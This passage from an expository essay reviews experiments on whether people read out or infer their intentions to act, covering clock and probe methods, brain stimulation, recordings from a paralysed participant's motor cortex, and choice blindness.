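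A bias would matter more if the feedback itself caused it. Rigoni and colleagues suggest that people may remember where the clock hand was at the beep and assume they decided a little earlier. A later beep would then make their estimate later, whatever they remembered of the decision. This would be an after-the-fact inference about the time, but a rather shallow one, made because a sharp sound is easier to locate on a clock than a vague urge. The delayed video had no beep, so it avoids that version of the problem, but it still showed people a movement that was easier to time than their decision.

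Experimenters could check how much of the effect comes from the clock by asking people to time something other than an intention, such as a faint touch just before the press, with a beep following at different delays. If the beep shifted the reported time of the touch as much as that of the decision, the shift would be weak evidence about intentions in particular. People don't need a beep to infer that they were touched, even if it affects when they think they felt the touch.

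### Knowing when and knowing whether

In his review of these experiments, Lavazza concludes that intentions are "partially reconstructed", since later events influence reported intentions. The experiments support a narrower claim, that people partly reconstruct the times of their intentions. A man who remembers that the lilacs were out when he proposed to his wife may work out that it was May. If someone convinced him that the lilacs had flowered late that year, he would change the date to June, but he would still be sure that he had proposed.

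A student who hears a late beep may report deciding 101 ms before the press instead of 127 ms, yet remain just as sure that she decided to press. The experimenters could not tell whether the beep affected her certainty, because they asked only when she had decided. Rigoni and colleagues told their students that they could skip the press on any trial, but the students did so less than 1% of the time. On nearly every trial they pressed a button on purpose, as they had agreed to do, and the experimenters assumed that they had made a decision whose time they could report.

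People might also infer, rather than read out, whether they intended something, using the press and their memory of the instructions. These experiments would not reveal this because the inference would always be correct. The identical times for intending and moving also don't show that there was no separate intention. People can give two events the same time because the events were close together, or because they have no good record of when either occurred.

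To test whether people infer that they intended an action, an experimenter would need actions that could have been either deliberate or accidental, such as key presses that were sometimes slips of the finger. The experimenter would ask participants whether they meant to press the key. To show inference, the late beep or some other consequence would have to change the answer from no to yes while everything before the press stayed the same. A 44 ms shift in the reported time of the intention is not evidence that this would happen.

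## Whether people can report an intention before they act

Suppose a friend asks the woman, as she comes through the door and before she reaches for the light switch, whether she is about to turn on the light. If she answers then, her answer can't be an after-the-fact inference, because she hasn't yet felt the press, heard the click or seen the lamp come on. A late beep or a delayed video can shift the time people give for an intention only because they answer after they have moved.

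She could still infer her intention from other evidence, such as the dark room, her habits or a thought she has just had. *Are we aware of what we are about to do?* contrasts prospective theories, in which a conscious intention is a readout of preparation for the action, with retrospective theories, in which people add the intention afterwards to an account of what they did. If people can report their intentions before acting, retrospective theories cannot explain every report.

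### Stopping at a random tone

Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett introduced the probe method in *The timing of the conscious intention to move* (2008). People moved whenever they liked while tones sounded at random times. If they were already intending to move when they heard a tone, they had to cancel the movement, and otherwise they had to ignore the tone. They did not have to watch a clock or remember a time.

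Matsuhashi and Hallett worked out when the intention began from the tones that came before completed movements. If the tones had no effect, their random schedule would determine how many fell at each interval before a movement. But when a tone sounds while a person is intending to move, she cancels the movement, and the tone drops out of the count because no movement follows it. This leaves a gap in the distribution that begins where people start to cancel and ends at what researchers call the point of no return, just before the movement, when it is too late to stop.

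If the schedule implies that e tones should fall at a certain interval before a movement, and only o of them do, people cancelled after about 1 − o/e of the expected tones. *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* (Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar, 2016) gives an example from one participant. At one point in the gap, the schedule implied seven tones, but only two came before a button press. The participant had presumably cancelled after the other five, which is 71% of the seven.

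Matsuhashi and Hallett estimated that the intention began 1.42 seconds before the movement, about seven times as early as Libet's W. *Probing for intentions* points out that this estimate rests on two assumptions. One is that people can check instantly whether they intend to move. If checking takes 0.3 seconds, someone whose intention begins 1.1 seconds before the movement will cancel the movement after a tone that came 1.4 seconds before it, and the estimate will be 0.3 seconds too early. The other assumption is that hearing the tone and checking do not disturb the movement. If a tone simply delayed the next movement by a second, few movements would follow soon after a tone, and a gap would appear even if nobody had been aware of an intention.

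### Tones and a clock with the same people

Verbaarschot and colleagues gave twelve people both tasks. In the task with tones, they looked at landscape photographs and pressed a button with their left or right thumb when they wanted the next one. In the clock task, they also chose which button to press and when, and then reported where the clock hand had been when they first felt the intention. The estimated start of the intention was, on average, 2.17 seconds before the press in the task with tones and 0.145 seconds before it in the clock task. The estimate from the task with tones was earlier for every participant, by 0.75 to 3.06 seconds.

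Known errors in the two methods are too small to explain a two-second difference. Participants took about 0.3 seconds to press a button after hearing a beep. If checking an intention took as long, the estimate from the tones would still be about −1.9 seconds. When participants used the clock to time a sound, their error averaged less than 0.1 seconds.

Huang and colleagues describe a model that Matsuhashi and Hallett use to explain such differences. In this model, preparation for a movement builds up and passes two thresholds. Once it passes the lower, latent threshold, a person can tell that she intends to move if something draws her attention to the intention. Once it passes the higher, spontaneous threshold, she notices the intention unprompted. Similarly, someone absorbed in a book may not notice that she is hungry, but say so at once when asked. A tone can prompt a person to notice an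 intention that has passed only the latent threshold, whereas a person watching a clock waits until she notices the intention unprompted.

Verbaarschot and colleagues favour a similar account, in which intending is a process with several stages and the two methods detect it at different stages. If so, we might expect people with early times on one task to have early times on the other. The correlation between the two times, calculated from the published values for each participant, is about 0.01. This is only weak evidence against the account, because a correlation from twelve people is very imprecise and the two thresholds could vary independently from person to person.

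The two tasks may also have asked about different intentions. In the tone task, someone who plans to press the button in the next couple of seconds can truthfully say that she already intended to press it, so she should cancel when she hears the tone. In the clock task, she has to wait until she feels that she wants to press now. She would be reporting a distal intention in the tone task, though a very short-range one, and a proximal intention in the clock task, and both reports could be accurate.

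### Brain activity before the question

If people asked whether they intend to move read their answers from their preparation to move, that preparation should be further along when they say yes than when they say no. Researchers can check this by averaging the brain activity leading up to the question instead of the activity leading up to the movement. This also avoids the selection effect that can produce a smooth drift before movements.

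In *Latent awareness* (2019), Elisabeth Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues probed people at random times while they made movements at their own pace. People who were already preparing to move when a probe came were to answer yes by moving at once. A drift like the readiness potential came before the probes that people answered yes to, but not before the others. This is weaker evidence for the latent threshold than it first looked, because a probe could come when someone could no longer stop the movement she had been preparing. Her movement then counted as a yes, whether or not she had been aware of intending it.

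In *Preparation and execution of voluntary action both contribute to awareness of intention*, Schultze-Kraft, Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues (2020) used a brain-computer interface that monitored each person's brain activity and triggered a cue either when it detected a readiness potential or when it detected none. The cue told the person to move or not to move, and the person then reported whether they had been about to move when it appeared. People were more likely to say yes if the potential had been present, and also more likely if they had just moved.

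This experiment comes close to making the two comparisons that distinguish reading an intention from inferring it. When the cue was the same, people's answers depended on their brain activity before it. Their answers also depended on whether they moved after the cue, although the question was about the moment before it. So if people move before they answer, they may draw on later evidence even when an experimenter interrupts them before they act.

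The interface detected the readiness potential rather than produced it, so people may have based their answers on something else that accompanies it. People who were already prepared may also have responded faster to a cue to move, and inferred from their speed that they had been about to move. *Probing for intentions* adds that the interface probably detected only the last part of the potential. A comparable system predicted movements 0.62 seconds ahead on average, with 78% accuracy, whereas the potential begins more than 1.5 seconds before a movement.

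In 2023, Parés-Pujolràs, Matić and Haggard had people make the movements with one hand and answer with the other. The readiness potential no longer differed between the two answers. They suggested that movements already under way had confounded the 2019 result.

*Probing for intentions* describes a more direct test of that suggestion. Twenty-four students waited about three seconds on each trial and then pressed the space bar whenever they felt like it. If a tone sounded before they pressed it, they had to stop, and a second later the experimenters asked whether they had been preparing to move. The students said yes on 27% of the trials with a tone, no on 40% and "unsure" on 9%. On the other 24%, they pressed the bar within 200 ms of the tone, presumably because they could no longer stop.

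The researchers analysed the 20 students who had a visible readiness potential. Brain activity in the last quarter of a second before the tone did not differ between trials where students answered yes and trials where they answered no. The data were about eleven times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. When the researchers counted failures to stop as yes answers, a drift appeared before "yes", much as it had in 2019.

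Beta activity, a faster brain rhythm that weakens over the motor cortex before a movement, was a better candidate for what the students relied on. Activity in the lower part of the beta range differed between the two answers (p = 0.004), but a second analysis slightly favoured no difference. The article also gives opposite directions for the effect in its results and discussion.

The researchers also simulated several ways people might produce their answers. Only one model based on the readiness potential fitted the recordings. In it, activity wanders randomly towards a threshold, and people say they were preparing if it happens to rise during the 200 ms after the tone. Their answer would then depend on an internal process before any movement, but on activity that came after the moment they were asked about. The model also predicts a difference in brain activity just after the tone. The recordings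 did not show this difference, though the brain's response to the sound may have hidden it. The researchers think people more likely relied on some other signal, such as beta activity.

### Interrupting people as they type

Pressing a space bar for no reason gives people little to be aware of, so Huang and colleagues wanted actions with a purpose and a content that people could easily report. They gave skilled touch typists 24 categories, such as animals, and a minute to type as many examples of each as they could. In some pauses between words, a tone sounded and a question appeared: "Were you about to type your next word?" Typists who answered yes then had to name the word or say they didn't know it.

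The analysis included 51 people, 23 in a first experiment and 28 in a second, which also recorded brain activity. Each person answered about 90 questions and said yes to about half of them.

Because the tones interrupted people's typing, Huang and colleagues had to estimate when each person would otherwise have started the next word. They did this with a statistical model of the pauses that no tone had interrupted, which grew longer over the minute as people ran out of words. They then calculated how the chance of a yes rose as the predicted start came closer, and took the time at which it reached 50% as the time of the intention. This was 1.08 seconds before the predicted start in the first experiment (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.77) and 1.30 seconds before it in the second (0.77 to 1.82).

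Simulations suggested that the method placed the intention too late, and correcting for this gave estimates of 1.88 and 1.79 seconds before the next word. The average pause in the second experiment was 2.16 seconds, so the corrected estimate would put the intention less than 0.4 seconds after the previous word. This comparison is rough, because tones were more likely to interrupt long pauses than short ones. But an intention that early would make sense if people often had the next word in mind as they finished the last, as they might when "frog" leads to "toad". Huang and colleagues warn against comparing their times directly with those from other methods, since there is no real movement to check their times against.

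They place more weight on the brain recordings. In 26 people, a drift like the readiness potential was stronger in the second before a tone when they went on to say yes (p = 0.006). The average difference was about half as large as its spread between people (d = 0.53). Beta activity was slightly weaker before a yes, but not significantly (p = 0.06). These tests were one-tailed, so they counted only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p values, and the drift result would still be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

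Movements already under way are a less likely explanation here than in the 2019 experiment, because typists had to type "Yes" or "No". Those who could not stop often typed their next animal instead, and the researchers excluded these responses.

However, the drift was also larger than the readiness potential before uninterrupted words, even though the tones came at varying times before the next word, which should have blurred and shrunk it. It was also strongest further forward on the head than usual. Huang and colleagues suggest that their tones often fell in long pauses, when people were switching between groups of animals, and that the drift before an action is larger after a long pause. The drift may also reflect the search for a word. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether a typist was searching for a word, had found one or was preparing to type it when the tone sounded. Typists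 also said yes more often early in the minute, when words came easily.

### Whether the question creates the answer

A person who hears "Were you about to get up?" may decide to get up because of the question. In Verbaarschot and colleagues' study, three of the twelve participants said that a tone sometimes made them feel that they intended to press, and six found it hard to judge whether they had already intended to. The researchers argue that a tone did not always create an intention, because people ignored tones that came early enough. The typists' many "no" answers support the same point.

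But the tone might create an intention only when people are nearly ready to act. If so, people would say yes more often as the movement approached, and the brain activity before the tone would be further along when they did. Huang and colleagues found both patterns, so their main results do not show that the typists already had an intention when the tone sounded.

The words that the typists named provide better evidence. Touch typists always press a given key with the same hand, so the first letter of a word shows which hand would have started typing it. When typists said yes, activity in the second before the tone was already stronger over the side of the brain that controls that hand. If they had thought of the word only after the question, the earlier activity should not have matched its first letter.

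The statistics for this result are weak. It was significant with a one-tailed test (p = 0.03, d = −0.40) but would narrowly miss significance with a two-tailed one. It was not significant in a reanalysis of 20 participants with a different electrical reference (p = 0.08). The researchers also could not check whether the activity was absent before a "no", because people who said no did not name a word.

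Even if the typist already had "toad" in mind when the tone sounded, she may have inferred from the word that she intended to type it. She knows that she has to type every animal she thinks of, so she can conclude that she was about to type "toad". She would then be reading out the word and inferring the intention. Carruthers and Rimkevičius would expect people to use a word in mind this way. Huang and colleagues conclude that conscious intentions involve, at least in part, a "non-inferential readout" of the brain's preparation. Their results count against inference from the finished action, but not against inference from a word already in mind.

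An experimenter could separate the word from the intention by letting people skip any animal they liked. Having a word in mind would then no longer mean they were going to type it. After each answer, the experimenter would tell them to carry on as they had intended. If people with a word in mind could reliably say whether they had been about to type it or skip it, they would be using more than the word. They might still be inferring their intention from another thought, such as "not that one", so the experiment would narrow down the evidence they use but not settle whether they infer.

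People could also answer by judging how long they had waited. In the space-bar experiment, students were more likely to say they had been preparing when the tone came later in the trial. The researchers took this as a sign that the students were doing the task properly. But a student with no access to her preparation could have noticed that about four seconds had passed and concluded that she must have been about to press. The typists' timing curve has the same problem, because the more time has passed since the last word, the closer the predicted start of the next one. However, a typist could not work out which word to name from elapsed time.

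### Why the clock gives a different picture

In clock experiments, people do not reliably report an earlier intention when the readiness potential starts earlier. Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer had people choose which index finger to move and time their intention with Libet's clock. According to Lavazza, the potential tended to start later on trials where people reported early awareness, the opposite of what we would expect if its onset produced the awareness. Gavenas (2023) contrasts this kind of result with the probe studies that did find a relationship, and argues that the conflict leaves the connection between the potential and conscious will unclear.

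One reason for the conflict may be that people in probe studies report whether they are preparing to move, while people in clock studies report when they first intended to. If neural activity fluctuates before crossing a threshold, its level when a tone sounds gives some indication of how close a person is to moving. But the start of the averaged potential need not correspond to any event on a single trial, so there may be nothing at that moment for the person to report.

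The clock experiments also look only at trials that ended in a movement. Brain activity should vary less across these trials, which makes any relationship between that activity and people's answers harder to detect. Tones interrupt people both near to moving and far from it, so a relationship should be easier to detect. Later evidence can also shift clock reports, which would hide a relationship further.

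But the difference this explains may not exist. The 2019 experiment probably counted some movements already under way as reports of preparation, and the experiments of 2023 and 2025 found no relationship between the readiness potential and people's answers. The typing experiment did find one, but the brain activity was unusual and may have come partly from thinking of words. There is therefore fairly good evidence that probes give earlier times than clocks, but weaker evidence that answers to probes are related to the early part of the readiness potential.

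Even when people only answer yes or no about whether they were aware of a move, their answers may show no clear relationship to the late readiness potential. In *Neural mechanisms of awareness of action*, people played a sliding-block game and were aware of making some moves but not others. A drift resembling the late readiness potential came before both kinds of move, and its size did not differ significantly between them. However, an earlier brain signal was larger before the moves people were unaware of.

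The two methods give more consistent results for activity over the side of the brain that controls the chosen hand. In Haggard and Eimer's experiment, this activity began earlier on trials where people reported earlier awareness, and in the typing experiment it was present before people said they were about to type. People may therefore become aware of an intention only once the brain is preparing a particular movement, rather than when the general drift begins. However, Huang and colleagues cite a clock study with contrary results and call their own evidence on this point modest.

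These experiments also don't show that people's answers depend on the preparation. Apart from cueing people to move or not move, the researchers let readiness vary on its own and compared it with what people said. A typist who has just thought of "toad" will probably start preparing to type it and will also say that she was about to. Her answer would then correlate with her brain activity even if she based the answer entirely on the word. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to change the preparation without making her think of a word.

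## What recordings and stimulation of the brain show

Before removing diseased brain tissue, surgeons often pass a weak current through nearby areas to find out what those areas do. The patient is awake and can describe what she feels. Researchers can therefore alter the activity that normally precedes a movement and see whether her reports change, instead of waiting for that activity to vary on its own.

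### Urges produced by an electric current

Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991), in *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, mapped the inner surfaces of the frontal lobes, which include the supplementary motor area, in 13 patients with severe epilepsy. The patients named pictures while the researchers stimulated one site after another for up to five seconds at a time, raising the current in small steps. Of the 299 sites, 129 produced a response, most often a visible movement. At 15 sites, in four patients, stimulation produced an urge to move or a feeling that a movement was about to happen.

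About half of those 15 sites were in one woman. She reported an "urge to move right thumb and index finger" at one site and a "need to do something with right hand" at another. Elsewhere, a current of 4 milliamps gave her an urge to move her right leg inward, but 5 milliamps rotated her right shoulder. So the urge was not always a weaker form of the movement that a stronger current would produce. At some sites, raising the current never produced a movement.

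The patients had been naming pictures, not planning to move, and when they felt only an urge, they had no movement to explain. Their reports changed when the current changed their brain activity. This kind of comparison can reveal that reports are read from internal processes, and the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people learn of their intentions only by watching what they do.

The patients may still have been interpreting a sensation. Another patient described a tensing of her upper arm as if she "was going to move it", and a slightly stronger current made the arm tremble. She may have felt her muscles tighten and concluded that a movement was coming. The woman who wanted to move her thumb could have done the same, since the researchers looked for visible movements and might have missed slight tension. She also reported an urge, which is not yet an intention.

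For *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (2009), Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues stimulated the parietal cortex, toward the back of the brain, in seven patients during awake brain surgery. Stimulation on the right side produced a strong intention and desire to move the left hand, arm or foot. On the left side, it produced an intention to move the lips and to talk. When the researchers increased the current, patients believed they had made the movements, although electrodes detected no activity in the muscles. Asked whether he had moved, a 76-year-old man quoted in Discover magazine said, "No. I had a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth." After a stronger pulse, a 42-year-old man exclaimed that his hand had moved.

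Muscle tension can't explain these reports, but mental imagery might. Desmurget suggested that the stronger current reached areas that simulate how an intended movement should unfold. The Psychologist links the frontal areas to carrying out a movement and the parietal areas to predicting what it will feel like. If the current made the older man anticipate the feeling of his tongue rolling, he might have taken this as a sign that he wanted to roll it. Rimkevičius thinks this is how people ordinarily learn of decisions they haven't yet carried out. The experiment therefore shows that reports of intention can depend on brain activity without any movement, but not that patients were aware of the intention itself. It would help to know whether patients could tell such an urge from a vivid image of moving, which they could practise forming before surgery.

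Stimulating the premotor cortex had the opposite effect. Patients moved their mouths or limbs but firmly denied having moved. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, patients were already moving a hand when stimulation stopped it. When the stimulation was over the premotor cortex, they did not realise that the hand had stopped. Stimulating an area that receives sensations from the body also stopped the hand, but patients were aware that it had stopped.

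These results make it unlikely that people find out what they are doing just by observing their bodies. However, the results concern whether people know that they moved, and someone who wrongly believes that her hand is still moving may be right that she intended to move it.

### Damage to the parietal cortex

If the parietal cortex contributes to reports of intention, damage to it should change them. *Altered awareness of voluntary action after damage to the parietal cortex* (Sirigu, Daprati and colleagues, 2004) reports that patients with parietal damage could say when they started to move but not when they first became aware of intending to. They placed this awareness at roughly the time of the movement, whereas healthy people placed it about 200 ms earlier. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, which also helps control movement, answered like healthy people.

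The parietal patients' reports are a problem for the idea that people date an intention by subtracting a fixed lag from the time of the movement. The patients knew when they had moved, so they could have subtracted a fifth of a second and given a normal answer. They didn't, which suggests that healthy people use something else, which the damage had removed. Sirigu and colleagues propose that the parietal cortex predicts the upcoming movement, and that this prediction might be what people are aware of.

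But the patients' brain damage was also present after the movement, so it could have disrupted how they stored or recalled the time of the urge. A magnetic pulse after the movement can similarly shift the time that healthy people report. People without brain damage also give the same time for intending and moving when nobody has taught them to separate the two.

### Neurons that fire before the reported urge

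Electrodes inside the brain can also record single neurons while people use Libet's clock. Lavazza describes a 2011 study in which Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman recorded 1,019 neurons in 12 people who moved a finger whenever they liked. More and more neurons became involved over the 1.5 seconds before the time people said they had decided to move, particularly in the supplementary motor area. From 256 neurons in that area, the researchers could predict the decision on single trials with over 80% accuracy, 700 ms before the reported time. *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions* reports that when people chose which hand to move, activity rose more on the side of the brain opposite that hand.

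Neural activity can predict a reported decision even if the report doesn't depend on that activity. People usually say they decided shortly before they moved, so neurons that predict the movement will also predict the report. To tell whether the neurons track the movement or the report, researchers need to use the variation in the interval between the reported decision and the movement.

Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit mechanisms of intention*, used electrodes to record activity in the posterior parietal cortex of two people whose arms and legs were paralysed. On each trial, a cue indicated whether to shrug a shoulder, which they could still do, or try to squeeze a hand. They chose when to do it, then reported the time on a clock when they had felt the urge. Activity rose sharply hundreds of milliseconds before the reported time.

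The researchers then lined up the trials in two ways, by the reported urge and by the start of muscle activity. A neuron's response should look sharper when trials are lined up by the event it is tied to. Every type of neuron fitted the movement better or showed no clear difference. Aflalo and colleagues concluded that this part of the brain prepares movements but does not directly produce awareness of wanting to make them. However, people make some error when they read the time of an urge off a clock, while electrodes time muscle activity precisely. This alone could make the neurons appear to fit the movement better. A control analysis counted against this explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that the difference in measurement prevents a firm conclusion.

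One participant, N.S., also did an experiment in which she could opt out of any trial before learning which movement it required. She chose to do about 65% of the 286 trials. On those trials, the cue set off activity specific to the movement. When she had opted out, this activity either did not appear or quickly died away. The early activity therefore resulted from her decision to do the task. Before the cue appeared, her decision could not be detected in the neurons' activity, so other parts of the brain presumably stored it.

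In another task, N.S. freely chose whether to move her shoulder, thumb or index finger, and was told to move as soon as she decided. The neurons carried information about her next movement at about the time she made the current one, even when she waited at least 1.9 seconds before making it. Aflalo and colleagues think this preparation was outside her awareness. But she didn't report when she had chosen each movement in this task, so she may sometimes have already known what she would do next.

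N.S.'s experience with a virtual piano suggests that she did not always know what she intended. A computer decoded finger movements from her brain activity and played the corresponding notes. She sometimes felt that "the keys just automatically hit themselves without me thinking about it." The notes fitted the tune she wanted to play, so if she had inferred her intentions from the results, she could easily have said that she meant to play each one. Yet she said that she did not have to move her fingers. A defender of Wegner's theory could answer that the computer gave her another explanation for the notes.

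If these neurons don't produce the experience of intending, others must. Richard Andersen, one of the researchers, suggests in Caltech's *New insights into the neuroscience behind conscious awareness of choice* that a neighbouring area, the inferior parietal lobule, monitors the preparation and generates awareness of it. This idea fits the results of Desmurget's team, who stimulated the inferior parietal region. But the original question then applies to this monitoring, because the lobule could register the activity directly or combine it with other evidence.

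### An intended movement that never happens

*Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment in which a device closed a paralysed participant's hand. The participant was a 27-year-old man who had injured his spinal cord eight years earlier and had used the device for over five years. He had 96 electrodes in the hand area of his primary motor cortex, the last part of the cortex to process a movement before the signal goes to the spinal cord.

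At the start of each session, he imagined opening or closing his right hand while a computer learned to recognise the resulting brain activity. During the experiment, he tried to close the hand whenever he felt the urge. When the computer's output crossed a threshold, a sleeve of electrodes around his forearm stimulated the muscles, making his hand squeeze a ball. A tone followed 300 ms later. After about three seconds, he said where the hand of a clock had been when he intended to move, when he moved or when he heard the tone. He knew before each trial which of these he would report.

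In most people, intending to move and moving are so closely linked that an experimenter cannot remove one and keep the other. Here the researchers could switch off the muscle stimulation, so that he intended to move but his hand stayed still. They could also tell him not to imagine moving and close his hand themselves at a random moment. He gave these average times, relative to the start of the movement or, when there was none, to the moment the computer would have started it:

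| What happened | Reported intention (ms) | Reported movement (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Intention, movement and tone | −597 | −526 |
| Intention and tone, no movement | −796 | not applicable |
| Movement and tone, no intention | not asked | −355 |

He dated his intention 199 ms earlier when no movement followed it (p = 0.02), and dated the movement 171 ms later when no intention preceded it. When both occurred, they seemed only 71 ms apart, but the times he gave when each occurred alone differ by 441 ms. Noel and colleagues call this shortening of the perceived interval intention-action binding, by analogy with the binding between an action and its effect.

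The computer's output rose to the threshold in much the same way whether or not the hand then moved, which suggests that his preparation was similar in both cases. The comparison therefore comes close to changing only the later evidence, and his report changed, as we would expect if he partly inferred the time.

He could still date his intention when his hand did not move, perhaps by counting back from the tone. In trials with a movement, he placed the intention 385 ms before the time he gave for the tone. The time he gave for the tone did not change reliably when his hand stayed still, so counting back by the same amount would not have changed the time he gave for his intention. That time did change, so he either drew on something from before the tone or counted back by a different amount. The margin of error around the reported intention was also wider without a movement, as cue combination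 would predict when a person loses one source of evidence.

His answers could be mostly read out or mostly inferred, because nobody measured how long before a movement he assumed his intention occurred. Suppose his internal signal indicated −796 ms and the movement seemed to occur at −355 ms. If he assumed that he intended to move at the moment he moved, the movement shifted his answer by 199 ms out of a possible 441, so it had a weight of 0.45. If he assumed that he intended to move 200 ms earlier, the possible shift was only 241 ms, and the weight rises to 0.83.

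### Matching his reports to his neurons

The recordings provide separate evidence that reports of intention are read from internal processes. In trials without a movement, Noel and colleagues aligned the activity of all the electrodes to the time when the participant said he had intended to move. On average, the activity rose clearly above its usual level 14 ms after that time. To test how exact the match was, they shifted each reported time at random and checked when the response became noticeably weaker. Shifts of up to about 120 ms made little difference, so the data support a match to within roughly a tenth of a second, not to within 14 ms.

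Even that holds only if the man dated his intentions correctly. He dated movements about 455 ms too early and tones about 512 ms too early. Correcting for this error, as Libet did with the skin pulse, would place his intention about half a second later, well after the rise in activity.

The match also calls for caution because averaging across trials may have made the activity seem to start earlier than it did. When the researchers closed his hand at random moments, activity rose 7 ms after the time he gave for the movement. But he could not have anticipated these movements, and he usually placed movements hundreds of milliseconds before they happened, with an error that varied from trial to trial.

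Even if his reports were off by a constant amount, they could still vary with his brain activity from one trial to the next. Libet's averages couldn't show whether reports varied in this way. Noel and colleagues examined 66 neurons from the first session. For eight of them, the number of times the neuron fired in the second before the movement correlated with the time he gave for his intention. Only one neuron's firing correlated with the time he gave for the movement, and none correlated with the time of the tone.

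With 66 neurons and the usual threshold for significance, about three would pass by chance. Eight did, but neurons recorded close together often vary together, so the excess is weaker evidence than it would be from independent neurons. His reports of intention also varied about one and a half times as much as his reports of the movement and the tone, which left more variation for the neurons to correlate with. The finding is still some of the most direct evidence that a reported time depends on activity before the movement, though the researchers didn't alter that activity and describe their results as correlational.

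It is also unclear which activity he would have been reading. The computer's output began to differ between intended and unintended movements 1.1 seconds before the hand moved, about half a second before the time he reported for his intention. In the 2011 study, the activity of frontal neurons changed even earlier relative to the reported time. Noel and colleagues speculate that the brain can prepare a movement for some time without producing it, and that people experience an intention when the motor cortex changes to a pattern that can produce the movement. If so, the earlier activity could influence what people do without being what they report.

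The computer's output was also related to the binding. In the third of trials with the highest overall output, he dated his intention later and his movement earlier than in the third with the lowest. But the overall output included activity after the hand had moved, so higher output could have reflected stronger preparation, stronger feedback from the movement, or both.

### One unusual participant

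All of these results come from one man, and years of injury and training may have changed how he experiences his actions. Noel and colleagues suggest that his half-second error may come from long-term adjustment to the injury or the device, or from the delay before he answered. His sense of his fingers' position was also impaired, so he had less bodily evidence of the movement than most people would. The researchers think controlling his hand through a computer may have strengthened the binding, and they recommend repeating the experiment with healthy people.

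*Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* reanalysed his data and added healthy people who used a similar device with scalp electrodes. They repeated an earlier experiment in which he had rated his sense of agency for movements made on cue, but not the one in which he reported when he formed his intentions, so nobody yet knows whether the 199 ms shift is typical.

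When the researchers closed his hand at random, they also did not ask whether he had intended the movement. He knew that he was not supposed to imagine moving, so he would probably have said no. They could learn more by closing his hand unexpectedly in a series where he was free to move, and then asking whether he had meant to close it. If he sometimes said yes although the recordings showed no preparation, he would be inferring the intention itself from the movement, not just when the intention occurred.

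Kühn and Brass came closer to this test with healthy people. Lavazza describes how participants pressed a button as fast as they could when a letter appeared. Sometimes a signal then told them to stop, or to decide whether to go on or stop. If they pressed the button after being told to decide, the experimenters asked whether they had decided to press it or had failed to stop in time. In some cases, people said they had decided, although their reaction times indicated they had failed to stop. This is better evidence that people can be wrong about whether they decided than a shift in the times they report from a clock. But the experimenters inferred the lack of a decision from the speed of the press, and participants had already intended to press the button when the letter appeared, so some may have been reporting that intention.

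### Moves that people do not notice

In ordinary life, people also make deliberate movements without noticing them. *Neural mechanisms of awareness of action*, the experiment with the sliding-block game, traces the disagreement over what makes people aware of an action to Wilhelm Wundt and William James. Wundt thought awareness came from the mental process that generates the action, while James thought it came from the sensations that follow.

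The researchers had 67 people play the game while watching a video whose details they had to remember, so that they would make some moves without noticing. From time to time the board disappeared, and players had to pick their last move from four options and say how confident they were. The researchers counted players as aware of a move if they chose correctly and their confidence was in their top quarter, and as unaware if they chose wrongly and their confidence was in their bottom quarter.

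The researchers compared brain activity around the two kinds of move in 57 of these people. A positive signal over the front of the head, which began about 100 ms before the move, was larger when people were aware of the move. So was a signal that usually accompanies awareness of a touch, which came about 120 ms after the move. The researchers conclude that Wundt and James were both partly right.

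These signals fit the view that reports combine what comes before an action with what comes after it, but they don't establish it. As the experiment went on, people were aware of fewer moves and their pupils shrank, which suggests that they were growing less alert. Someone who is paying more attention may prepare a move more strongly, feel it more clearly and remember it better, even if her later answer depends on only one of these. People were also less often aware of a move when the question came later, so they may have noticed some moves and then forgotten them.

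The quiz tested whether people knew which block they had moved, not whether they had meant to move it. A player who was following the video and could not name her last move might still have made it on purpose, just as someone who can't remember locking the front door may have locked it on purpose.

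## Whether people know what they intended and why

A late beep can change when a student says she decided to press a button, but she still knows which button she meant to press. Being wrong about what she chose, or why, would be more serious. To test whether people make such errors, researchers have secretly changed the result of a choice and asked people to explain the choice.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, the person pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some trials, the person had to pick it up and explain the choice. On three trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected face instead.

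People noticed the swap at the time on 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the trick and let them pick out any photographs they suspected had been swapped. Even including these later reports, people detected no more than 26% of the swaps. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces looked less alike. The researchers also described the trick as a hypothetical experiment to people who had reported nothing odd, and 84% of them said they would have noticed it. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

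The swap changes only what people see after they choose, so an explanation based on the new photograph is an after-the-fact inference. Some explanations clearly were based on it. For example, someone who had picked a dark-haired woman said that they loved blondes. Others matched the original choice. One person holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. That answer must have come from a memory of the first face, even though the person accepted the second. Many answers, such as praise for a nice face, would have suited either woman.

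### Comparing real and invented reasons

Independent raters who did not know which choices were real scored all the explanations from 1 to 5. They found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real and swapped choices. The average scores were between 3.1 and 3.5, so the lack of difference was not due to uniformly low scores. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but did so in only 5% of those explanations.

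Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, looked for subtler differences. They collected explanations from 80 new people and encouraged some of them to talk for up to a minute. After excluding the swaps that people noticed, they compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 of swapped ones on more than thirty measures, including hesitations, laughter, pronouns and sentence complexity. Only two differences were statistically significant, both in the longer explanations. People used slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives when they explained a real choice. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 explanations, and neither would remain significant after correcting for the number of measures tested. The same methods found more than twenty differences between men and women.

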